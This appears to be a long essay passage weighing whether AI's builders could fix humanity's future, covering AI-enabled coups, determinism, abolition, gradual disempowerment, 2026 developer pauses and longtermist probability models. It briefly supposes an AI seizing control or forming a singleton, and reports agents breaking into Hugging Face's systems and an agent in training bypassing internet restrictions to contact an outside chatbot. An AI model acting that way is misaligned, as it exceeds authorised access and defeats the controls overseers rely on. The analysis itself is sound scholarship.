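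One safeguard is that people would have to install their own replacements. If a president filled the army with machines that obeyed only him, generals would notice while they could still stop it. But this safeguard could weaken if armies adopted AI for ordinary reasons, such as keeping up with an enemy, and nobody checked carefully whose orders the systems would follow in a crisis.

A would-be dictator also has to trust the AI. An AI that can take over a country for him may keep control for itself, and if he has removed the human checks on his own power, he has also removed the checks on the AI. This risk may deter cautious people more than reckless ones.

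Opponents would have AI too, and a coup would be much harder if the police, the courts and the opposition all had systems nearly as good as the president's. That is one reason MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to act before an intelligence explosion. They suggest spreading data centres and the main parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and making sure many parties keep access to the best AI.

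A coup in one country wouldn't give its leader control of the world. A dictator in Washington or Beijing would control a large share of the world's AI companies but still face other nuclear powers. To become a singleton, he would need a decisive advantage over them. But the argument of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar is worrying even without a singleton. A permanent dictatorship in one large country would support a regional form of the weak fixing claim.

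### Who would hold the power

"The builders" could mean several groups with different interests. Bostrom distinguishes the people who work on a project from those who control it, and Grace adds that the people who make decisions for a company may not be the ones who decide what its AI does.

The scientists who built the atomic bomb had little say in its use. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and about seventy colleagues signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender. Truman apparently never saw the petition. Engineers at AI companies have more influence now, because their employers would struggle to replace them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but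 it couldn't run the company without its staff. Such a threat would be less effective against a company whose AI did most of the research.

Owners also have power. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg runs the company and holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he is effectively its owner too. Elsewhere, investors and the firms that supply computing power can put pressure on a laboratory without running it. During the dispute over Altman, Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, offered to hire him and anyone who wanted to follow.

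Governments could overrule all of these people if they acted in time. Bostrom expected powerful states to monitor or take over AI projects if they foresaw an intelligence explosion. He also worried that they might not notice a small, secret project, or that companies and academics might resist any suggestion that their research was dangerous. Secrecy now looks harder than in 2014. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists the largest one in operation at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. A government can hardly overlook a site that draws so much power, although it may not know what the machines inside are doing.

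Cortés conquered Mexico, but the Spanish Crown soon took control of its government from him, and in 1535 it sent a viceroy to rule. A company that gained a decisive advantage over its competitors might likewise lose that advantage to the state, unless the company was also stronger than the state.

An AI system might also decide humanity's future. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a human group to use it to form a singleton. One reason is that the AI may be more willing to take risks. Suppose a government controls a quarter of the world's resources and could gamble them on an even chance of gaining or losing everything. On average, the gamble would double its share from 25% to 50%. Most governments would refuse, because ruin would hurt them much more than world domination would help them. An AI that valued every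 additional unit of resources equally would accept. If its builders had given it that goal by mistake, they would have caused the outcome without intending it.

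## Whether inventors or wider forces set the course of technology

People who think that builders could fix humanity's future often also think that nobody can stop the technology from arriving. These beliefs are hard to combine, because the builders can decide a lot only if some of the technology's effects depend on who builds it. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society must adapt to it. The more of this view you accept, the less you can attribute to inventors' choices.

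Vinge held both beliefs, which are compatible if the technology is bound to arrive but how it arrives is still open. Railways developed this way. Once people had steam engines and iron rails, someone was going to combine them, but nothing in physics required the rails to be 4 feet 8½ inches apart. The engineer George Stephenson took roughly that distance from the colliery lines he knew in the north of England, and more than half of the world's railways still use it.

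Stephenson's choice of railway gauge has lasted two centuries, but it has made little difference to how anyone lives. So even if builders can choose how a technology arrives, that supports the claim that they could fix humanity's future only if their choices affect things that matter. Vinge thought those choices might affect whether people survive. But he also expected the world after the singularity to be deeply strange to us, however cleverly and kindly people brought it about.

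### Measuring how much depends on a choice

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way to work out how much of a lasting effect we can credit to one event. Take some feature of the world, such as a law. Let V be the total value it contributes if the event happens and T the time it lasts. Let ΔV and ΔT be the differences that the event makes to them. Then:

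- Significance is ΔV/ΔT, the average value per year of the extra time.
- Persistence is T.
- Contingency is ΔT/T, the share of the feature's duration that depends on the event.

The product of persistence, contingency and significance is ΔV. Suppose a feature would be worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods. Without the event, it exists only in the second and third periods and is worth 6 in total. With the event, it exists in all four and is worth 15. Persistence is 4, contingency is 2/4 and significance is 9/2, so ΔV is 9, the difference between 15 and 6.

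Now suppose a company gives its machines a rule that will last a million years, but a rival would have introduced the same rule six months later. Contingency is then one in two million, and the company has added six months of the rule, not a million years. If instead there is a 10% chance that the rival would have locked in something else, the company has added an expected 100,000 years. Even a modest doubt about inevitability can therefore matter enormously. (The rival's rule might have been just as good, in which case the world as a whole gains nothing.)

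This version of the framework works badly for Vinge's compromise. If the technology arrives on the same date and lasts just as long whatever its builders do, then ΔT is zero. Contingency is then zero too, and calculating significance means dividing by zero, even if the builders make the technology far better or worse. MacAskill and colleagues give a second version, in which contingency is ΔV/V, the share of the value that depends on the event. In the example of the four periods, that is 9/15, or 60%. The second version fits an inevitable technology better because it counts changes in quality as well as duration.

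### The abolition of slavery

MacAskill's main historical case for contingency is the abolition of slavery. In the late 1780s a small group of activists in London began to campaign against the slave trade. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) recounts that petitions from all over Britain soon reached Parliament and that many people stopped buying slave-grown sugar. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery itself, in most of the empire, in 1833.

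The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery mostly for economic reasons, because its West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were spreading. Research in the 1970s undermined the claim about profits by showing that the Atlantic slave economy stayed lucrative well into the nineteenth century. Christopher Brown, whose history of the British abolition movement MacAskill relies on, instead stresses the American Revolution, which made slavery a political issue and left Britons asking what their empire was for. Evangelicals and Quakers then found the cause useful for their other aims as well.

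Brown told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he thinks abolition was very unlikely, not just avoidable. He knows of no slaveholding society that decided on its own to end slavery. But he also says nobody can prove or disprove such a view, because we don't know what would have happened without the campaign.

80,000 Hours adds that a lasting campaign against slavery began only once, whereas an inevitable change should have begun in several places. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Britain's navy suppressed other countries' slave trading after Britain abolished its own, so nobody can tell whether those countries would have produced movements of their own. The campaign also began in the first industrial country, as you would expect if industrial society made abolition likely.

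Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, complains that MacAskill's account of abolition makes a hero of the Quaker campaigner Benjamin Lay and says very little about revolution, war or government payments to slaveowners. These are large omissions, since enslaved people in Haiti freed themselves in a revolution that began in 1791, the United States ended slavery through a civil war, and Britain paid its slaveowners £20 million. *What We Owe the Past*, an article in the journal *Logos*, also finds MacAskill's account historically naive.

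Abolition might still have been contingent even if it took all these people to bring it about. But the more people it took, the less it resembles a small group choosing the future. Wyman-McCarthy also notes that MacAskill emphasises the contingency of the activists' choices, while Brown emphasises the contingency of the moment in which they made them. If Brown is right, the London campaigners needed Britain to lose its American colonies first, which they could not control.

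### Inventions that several people made at once

It is harder to argue that inventors set the course of technology than that campaigners do, because so many inventors had rivals. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and doesn't depend on any one inventor. They also thought that nobody could know inventions in advance, so they would probably have agreed with Popper that the details can't be forecast.

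A list like this shows that simultaneous invention is common, but not what share of inventions are simultaneous, because it leaves out everything that only one person invented. It also can't include inventions that people could have made but didn't. Ridley cites the wheeled suitcase, which seems to have occurred to nobody until very late. Bernard Sadow applied for a patent on one in 1970, the year after people landed on the Moon.

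In *What Technology Wants*, Kelly (2010) reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton studied Ogburn and Thomas's catalogue and found that inventors were more or less interchangeable. Chance alone could produce that result. Suppose that, over some period, many people each have a small chance of making a particular invention, so that on average one of them does. By the Poisson distribution, about 37% of such inventions will have no inventor, 37% will have one, and 26% will have two or more. About two in five of the inventions that appear will therefore have more than one inventor, even though more than a third of the possible inventions don't appear at all.

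If people keep trying for a second period of the same length, the share of inventions still missing falls to about 14%. So determinists are probably right that most useful inventions come eventually, but when they come may depend heavily on luck.

Being first can also matter when an invention was coming anyway. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone on 14 February 1876, the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for a very similar device. Americans would have had telephones without Bell, but his patents gave his company a monopoly until 1893. Its successor dominated American telephones until the government broke it up in 1984. Another winner might have run the network differently.

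### What happens when a leader dies

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tested whether individual leaders affect economic growth by studying those who died in office from illness or accidents. A bad economy often causes a change of leader, but they assumed that the timing of these deaths had nothing to do with the economy. Of the 1,108 leaders in their data, which covered 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 105 died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because political or economic trouble may lead to an assassination, and had enough growth data for 57 of the other deaths.

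For each death, they compared average growth in the T years before it with average growth in the T years after. Even if leaders don't matter, the two averages will differ by chance. The variance of that difference is 2σ²/T, where σ² is the variance of the country's annual growth. If σ is 5 percentage points and T is five years, the averages will typically differ by about 3.2 points even if leaders have no effect, so a single death is very weak evidence that they do.

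To combine the results from different leaders' deaths, Jones and Olken squared each change in growth, divided it by the variance that chance would produce, and took the average. That average should be close to 1 if leaders don't matter. They found larger changes than chance would explain, and estimated that a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changes annual growth by 1.5 percentage points. After ten years, an economy that grows at 3.5% a year is about 16% bigger than it would have been at 2%.

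The effect came from autocracies and was strongest where the ruler faced no parties or legislature. Jones and Olken found no effect in democracies, but their sample included only about twenty democratic leaders, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. They also found changes in monetary policy but no unusual changes in wars, which are too rare for the test to be very informative.

Jones and Olken later applied a similar method to assassination attempts between 1875 and 2004 (*Hit or Miss?*, 2009), using the fact that whether an attempt succeeds is partly luck. On average, successful assassinations of autocrats led to sustained moves towards democracy, so luck can change a country's institutions, at least for a while.

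These results are strong evidence that individuals sometimes matter. But they concern heads of state and effects over years or decades, so they only slightly support the claim that the singularity's builders could fix humanity's future. The method also can't detect a leader's influence if the successor is much the same kind of person. The heads of rival AI companies may each have enormous power, but replacing one with another may change little if they hire from the same pool, answer to similar investors and hold similar beliefs.

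### How interests shape designs

Many researchers who study technology explain its course by looking at the owners, customers and officials who decide which designs get money and which survive, rather than crediting brilliant inventors or treating technology as unstoppable. The political theorist Langdon Winner gave an example in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed expensive new moulding machines at his family's reaper factory in Chicago. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, but unskilled workers could run them, which let McCormick get rid of the skilled men who had organised the factory's union. He abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone.

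Winner thought that a technology can have results that nobody intended. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvests tomatoes, and plant breeders produced tougher tomatoes to suit it. The machine paid off only on large farms, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. In Winner's account, the scientists had built something useful and the growers who could afford it bought it, without any plot against small farmers.

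In 1984, the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker gave a similar account of the bicycle. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s because it was fast and daring, while other people thought it was dangerous. Makers tried many designs over the next twenty years. They introduced air-filled tyres to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists didn't care about these tyres until they discovered that they were also faster. The low-wheeled bicycle then won over both groups.

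Researchers call this approach the social construction of technology. Davis (2021) applies it to AI, assuming that people always develop technology for human purposes, whether economic, political or personal. Schneider's *Shells and peripherals* quotes the historian Leo Marx, who put the point more bluntly: "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen." Marx thought treating technology as an independent force relieves citizens of decisions they ought to make.

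A determinist can reply that the low-wheeled bicycle was better, and that the arguments among cyclists affected only how long it took to become standard. That seems right about bicycles, but it is less convincing about McCormick's machines, which were installed even though they were worse at their job. Neither case gives much support to the claim that the singularity's builders could fix humanity's future. If owners, buyers and officials shape a design, then its course was not inevitable, and the person who built it did not decide what it would do to the world.

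### The dispute over Mechanize's essay

In October 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, published an unusually direct defence of determinism. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but it will reach the bottom. They give four main reasons:

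1. Inventions follow quickly once they become possible. The computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available in about 2020, on their estimate, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.
2. Isolated societies converge. When the Spanish reached Mexico, they found people who had independently developed irrigation, street grids, the number zero and tax officials.
3. Nobody can hold back a technology that gives a quick and overwhelming advantage. Countries built nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop them, and the American government failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s.
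4. AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them, because a company can build a thousand cleaning robots for a thousand rooms, while a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room.

They conclude that full automation will come, and that people can only speed it up or wait for others to do so. They argue that two apparent exceptions have other explanations. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas instead. Nobody has had much reason to defy the rules against human cloning because it would take decades to bring any benefit.

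Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, replied point by point in *Technocalvinism*. He notes that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't use wheels to move goods, and that people lost the recipe for Roman concrete for well over a thousand years. His best example is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for solar and wind power long before either could compete with coal, because they wanted a less damaging substitute, and now both can compete. He also calls the determinists' position unfalsifiable, since they can dismiss any technology that people failed to develop as not decisive.

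That last complaint is a little unfair, because Barnett and colleagues would be wrong if many countries could build something that gives an overwhelming advantage and chose not to. Nuclear weapons come closer to this than they suggest. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa built six and took them apart. Germany and Japan could probably build them but haven't, partly because of American protection. Competition may have made the bomb almost inevitable, but it didn't determine how many countries would have one.

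On the fourth point, chess gives some support to each side. In his 1993 paper, Vinge suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, to see whether they could beat people or computers playing alone. For a while they could, and in 2005 two amateurs with three computers won such a tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. Yet professional chess players still have jobs, because spectators want to watch people play and organisers ban computers. Drago's hope that better tools will keep people competitive may therefore depend on similar rules, or on customers who care who does the work.

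In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller accepts a good deal of determinism but still rejects the conclusion. He thinks the British Empire was always going to lose America, Canada, Australia and India. But Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while the partition of India drove millions from their homes and killed hundreds of thousands. Someone who said in 1900 that Indian independence was inevitable would have been right but would have left out most of what mattered to the people living there.

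Keller's determinism also makes him more worried about automation. He compares it to the resource curse, in which governments that live off oil or minerals tend to treat their citizens badly because they don't need their citizens' work. *Human agency at stake* also accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what limits human agency.

### A future that nobody chose

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues developed a version of this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could permanently lose control of their future without a coup, a rogue superintelligence or anyone intending it. The mechanism has several steps:

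1. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, customers and audiences.
2. AI systems become cheaper or better in these roles. Each organisation has a reason to use them, and those that refuse fall behind.
3. As organisations need people less, people have less power to make demands.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies that profit from AI can pay for more political influence, for example, and governments may then write rules that favour them.
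5. Eventually people can no longer reverse the process, even if most of them want to.

Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would soon cripple it. If taxes on AI companies grow until wages supply only 10%, the same strike would be a nuisance. This can happen without any official disliking workers, and each step may look sensible. A finance minister who raises more money from profitable AI companies and less from nurses might even win votes.

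If Kulveit and colleagues are right, humanity's future could become locked in without any small group having chosen it, so the claim that the builders could fix that future would still be false. Like the designers of the tomato harvester, the builders would have helped cause an outcome they did not choose.

One reply is that people who don't work can still do well if they vote and own things. Pensioners in rich countries do hardly any paid work, and politicians are notoriously afraid of them. But pensioners live among workers, soldiers and police officers who have parents and expect to grow old. It is less clear who would defend the votes and property of a whole population that nobody needed. Norway is a more encouraging example. It has drawn a large share of its public revenue from oil for decades and is still a healthy democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. (Most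 Norwegians also still work.)

Others place their hopes in the AI systems themselves. If everyone had a loyal and very capable adviser, people would notice what was happening and could organise against it. This would help, but an adviser loyal to a chief executive might correctly tell her that her company will go bankrupt unless it replaces its staff this year. Loyal advisers would not remove competition, so they would have to help people agree on common rules while people still had enough power to enforce them.

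These replies don't refute the mechanism, but they make its outcome much less certain and especially weaken the claim that people couldn't reverse it. A process that takes decades gives voters many chances to object, though the same chances have not stopped climate change.

### How free developers were in 2026

If competition leaves developers as little freedom as the determinists suppose, they are unlikely to slow down while a rival is close behind. In February 2026 Anthropic did roughly what this predicts. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

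OpenAI's behaviour in the summer fits the prediction less well. In July its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). In early September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

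A longer interruption followed after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models and much of their other use. Reuters (2026) then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

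So a leading developer can stop, even with rivals close behind. It is harder to say how much freedom this shows. The August pause used up only two weeks, about an eighth of a four-month lead. The September pause risked much more of the lead, because OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident of its additional safeguards. But a company also has selfish reasons not to sell a product that ignores its instructions, particularly when the Senate is already investigating the company. A determinist can also fairly say that OpenAI delayed a technology without giving it up. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, so the pause may affect who leads more than how fast the field moves.

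Some of the companies' leaders say they want to slow down together. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally (ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, 2026). Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which slows a company down the least, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. A few days later Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown (ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

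Governments could change the incentives for every company at once. Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that OpenAI called for such rules on 9 September. But President Trump vowed at the end of the month never to "stifle" AI, and the accord that he and six companies signed is voluntary. New York is going further by requiring AI developers to register with the state from November, before its RAISE Act on advanced AI takes effect in January, according to WXXI News (2026) in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*. Registration alone won't slow developers down, but it gives officials a list of whom to regulate.

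The United States and China are due to hold the next exchange in their new AI dialogue by November. An agreement between them could let companies in both countries slow down without losing to the other side. The two governments would then set the limits through bargaining, and the builders would have to work within them.

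## Whether the present is unusually influential and whether its influence would last

The claim that AI's builders could fix humanity's future implies that decisions made within the lifetimes of people already alive would settle it, whether companies or governments make them. That would be surprising, because humanity may have millions of years ahead of it.

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought that if people acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period and could then spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk at Oxford, he said that if there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe, this may be the most critical part of the universe's history, because we could end what might otherwise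 become a civilisation lasting billions of years.

Parfit gave hardly any argument for this. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, identified two views that could support it. One is that we live in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", when people have the technology to destroy themselves but not yet the wisdom to control it. The other, which he associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, is that someone will soon invent a technology, probably superhuman AI, that lets the people alive at the time lock in their values.

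### What MacAskill tested

MacAskill asked whether people trying to do the most good should spend their money now or invest it for later. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so spending it now makes sense only if the present offers unusually good opportunities. He therefore measured a period's influence by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount directly during that period, rather than investing it.

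His main version of the hypothesis is that "we are among the very most influential people ever", out of an astronomical number who will ever live. "Among the very most" could mean among the top million. A restricted version compares us only with people who will live in the next 1,000 years, since few donors can hope to pass money on for longer than that.

Influence in this sense depends on knowledge. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole future of the human race but had no way of knowing it. That person would have lived at a pivotal time without being influential, and would also lack the foresight that the fixing claim requires.

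The strong version of the fixing claim implies MacAskill's hypothesis, because if the builders settled everything, nobody after them could have much influence. The weak version doesn't imply it, because several centuries could each fix a few important features of the world, and ours might not be the most influential of them.

### The argument from a low starting probability

MacAskill starts from a principle Bostrom called the self-sampling assumption. Before you look at evidence about your own position, you should treat yourself as a random pick from everyone who ever lives. Similarly, if you know only that you live in Scotland, your chance of being one of its 100 funniest people is 100 in 5.4 million. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, your chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in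 a row.

Suppose that history will last 10,000 centuries and that each is equally likely to be the most influential. The odds that ours is the most influential are then 1 to 9,999. To update those odds, you multiply them by how many times more likely your evidence would be if ours were the most influential century than if it were not. To reach even odds, your evidence would have to be about 10,000 times more likely.

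Statisticians call evidence of 100 to 1 "decisive", but here it would raise the probability only to about 1%. MacAskill says a well-run medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides evidence of about 3 to 1, which would raise it to 0.03%. He thought the arguments about superintelligence could hardly be stronger evidence than such a trial, because they were informal and mostly didn't use data, trends or well-understood mechanisms.

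One objection is that very improbable things happen all the time. If you shuffle a pack of cards and deal it out, the chance of getting that exact sequence was about 1 in 10⁶⁸, but you still believe what you see. MacAskill replies that living at the hinge of history is more like dealing the whole pack in perfect order, which should make you suspect that nobody shuffled it. If we conclude that we live at the most important time ever, he thinks we have probably reasoned badly. We can see what is happening around us more easily than what will happen in 5,000 years, and people who want more action to prevent extinction have a motive to think the danger is exceptional.

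### Whether the starting probability should be so low

Giving every century the same chance of being decisive ignores their order. Suppose that in each century there is a 10% chance that humanity either dies out or locks in its future, if neither has happened already. The chance that this happens in the coming century is 10%, in the next one 9%, and in the hundredth about 0.0003%. Early centuries are then far more likely to be decisive, because humanity may already have died out or locked in its future before the later ones.

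Nobody knows the real chance per century. Toby Ord suggested using a Jeffreys prior, a standard starting point for estimating an unknown probability. If an event hasn't happened in n centuries, this prior gives it a probability of 0.5/(n + 1) of happening in the next one. That is about 1 in 240 if we count the roughly 120 centuries since farming began, and about 1 in 6,000 if we count the 3,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens*. MacAskill objects that Ord's method is too sensitive to whom we count, as the gap between these figures shows. Still, both figures give our century a higher probability than 1 in 10,000.

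MacAskill prefers to treat reasons for expecting early influence as evidence instead of building them into the prior. He thinks the economy's fast growth is the best such evidence. Even 2% growth can't continue for 10,000 years, because each atom in the galaxy would then have to produce 10¹⁹ times today's total output. So if civilisation lasts, centuries of fast growth must be rare. Those centuries are also when people are most likely to invent the technologies that matter most.

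This can raise the probability a great deal. Suppose only three of the 10,000 centuries have fast growth, and you think there is a 50% chance that the most influential century is one of them. Each of the three then has a one-in-six chance. Living in one of them is therefore evidence of about 2,000 to 1 that ours is the most influential, far stronger than the evidence from the medical trial. But this relies on the 50%, which is a judgement about how technology affects history. It also gives our century no higher probability than the next, and if fast growth continues for another ten centuries, the probability for each drops below 4%.

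The present is also unusual because humanity lives on a single planet. A message can now reach almost anyone within seconds, whereas light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so if people spread across it, a small group may never again be able to affect everybody so easily. MacAskill accepts this as an important argument but adds that people may stay mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years.

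He also argues from experience that influence has risen as people have learned more. Educated Europeans in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural, so they would have done more good by passing their money on to us than by spending it on their own priorities. Our descendants may think the same of us. This is a good reason for modesty, but the argument assumes that our descendants will still be free to act on what they learn. If somebody locks in the main features of the world in 2060, people in 2300 won't be able to change them, even if they are wiser.

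### Mogensen's reply

Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill addresses a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought our time was decisive because humanity might not survive it, while MacAskill's version includes the assumption that humanity survives and has an astronomical number of descendants. If we knew that version was true, we would have no reason to worry about extinction.

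Mogensen suggests assuming only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. This changes the calculation. Let N be the number of centuries left, including this one, and suppose there is a 10% chance that N is 1 and a 90% chance that it is 10,000. The expected value of N is about 9,000, so it is tempting to give our century a chance of 1 in 9,000 of being the most influential one left. But the correct figure is the average of 1/N, not 1 divided by the average of N:

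0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/10,000 ≈ 0.1.

The starting probability is therefore about 10%.

The mathematics is right, but it supports Parfit more than the fixing claim. Nearly all of that 10% comes from the possibility that no centuries follow ours, which would make ours the most influential one left. People living in the last century also might not be able to save humanity from extinction. The claim that the builders will fix a constitution or a set of values for millions of years assumes a long future, and on that assumption the probability that our century is the most influential one left is again 1 in 10,000 before we look at the evidence.

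Mogensen also doubts the argument from experience because he can't tell where MacAskill draws the line between spending and investing. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment but seems to count changing a society's values as spending. People in 1600 affected us largely by shaping what we believe and can do. If that counts as investment, they look less influential than they were.

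### How MacAskill's view has moved

In 2020 MacAskill thought the hinge hypothesis "quite unlikely to be true". By 2025, in his summary of *Persistent Path-Dependence* for Forethought, he considered it fairly likely that, within our lifetimes, people would develop several ways to make their influence extremely persistent. He wasn't very confident of this, but thought it likely enough that steering such events would be very valuable. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* took a similar position in 2026.

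These positions are compatible, since a time can have lasting influence without being the most influential ever. But they are in tension, because moving from a probability of 1 in 10,000 to 20% requires either evidence that favors the claim by about 2,500 to 1 or a revised starting probability.

Some of MacAskill's earlier complaints about the evidence now have less force. He and Moorhouse base much of the case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* on measured trends. They point out that the best language models of early 2023 did little better than guessing on difficult science questions, while the best models two years later outscored people who had doctorates or were studying for them. They also estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. These trends are good evidence that the transition may be large and soon.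 They provide almost no evidence about whether the effects of anything people do during it would last, and the arguments on that question are still informal.

### How quickly effects wash out

Even at the most influential moment in history, people might achieve nothing that lasts. Suppose an effect has the same chance, r, of being undone each year. It then lasts 1/r years on average, and its chance of surviving t years is (1 − r)ᵗ.

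| Chance of ending each year (r) | Average duration | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 years | about 1 in 23,000 | practically none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 90% | practically none |
| 1 in a million | a million years | 99.9% | 37% |

A government with a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling each year would be remarkably stable, but it would almost certainly not last a million years.

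In practice nobody knows r, so averages are misleading. Suppose there is a 90% chance that r is 1 in 100 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in a million. The average duration is then about 100,000 years, but the effect has an even chance of ending within 81 years. An action may therefore have an enormous *expected* effect on the distant future even if its actual effect will probably end long before then.

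### Tarsney's model

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney uses r to test longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. A public health programme would save about 333 lives, which he counts as 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing human extinction would slightly raise the chance that civilisation still exists in 1,000 years, and he counts only the benefits after that.

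The result depends on a few quantities:

- The change in the probability of survival. Tarsney assumes that if everybody worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, they could raise it by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that work, so it raises the probability by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He considers this far too pessimistic, but wants to make things hard for longtermism.
- The value of survival. He assumes 6 billion years of healthy life per year on Earth. If people settle other stars, he adds 300 million a year for each star they reach, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light.
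- The rate r of events that cancel the difference the money made. A later catastrophe would do this by destroying the civilisation. So would a new intelligent species that replaced humanity if humanity had died out, because there would then have been a civilisation either way.

If people never leave the solar system, the expected benefit is roughly the change in probability times the yearly value, divided by r. That is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 billion / r, or 0.00012/r. To match the 10,000 healthy years from public health, r has to be as low as about 1 in 83 million. (Tarsney also ends the calculation after 500 million years, when the Sun may make Earth uninhabitable, but this hardly changes the threshold.)

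If people settle other stars, the number of stars within reach grows roughly with the cube of time. Dividing r by ten makes a civilisation last ten times as long and gives it up to 1,000 times as many stars, so the benefit can be 10,000 times as large. Under this assumption, extinction research is the better choice if r is below about 1 in 7,400.

| Rate of cancelling events per year (r) | Benefit if people stay in the solar system | Benefit if people settle other stars |
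|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |

The benefits are expressed as multiples of what the public health programme achieves. They also depend heavily on Tarsney's other assumptions. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and the solar system held 100 times as much value as Earth does now, extinction research would do more good than the programme even if people never left the solar system, provided r was below about 0.6% a year.

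Uncertainty strengthens the longtermist case. Even if settlement of the stars has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and r then has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a millionth or less, the research is still at least 47 times better on average. Tarsney is uneasy that the whole advantage may come from tiny probabilities of astronomical benefits. This unease matters even more for the fixing claim, which needs far more than a one-in-a-million chance of shaping the distant future.

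### What lock-in would have to do

To have a better than even chance of lasting a million years, an arrangement needs an average yearly risk of ending, r, below about 7 in 10 million. That risk includes wars, coups, sabotage, faulty software and changes of mind. Technology that preserves values and enforces rules could remove some of these causes. MacAskill adds that powerful people with much better forecasts would be less likely to lose their power by mistake.

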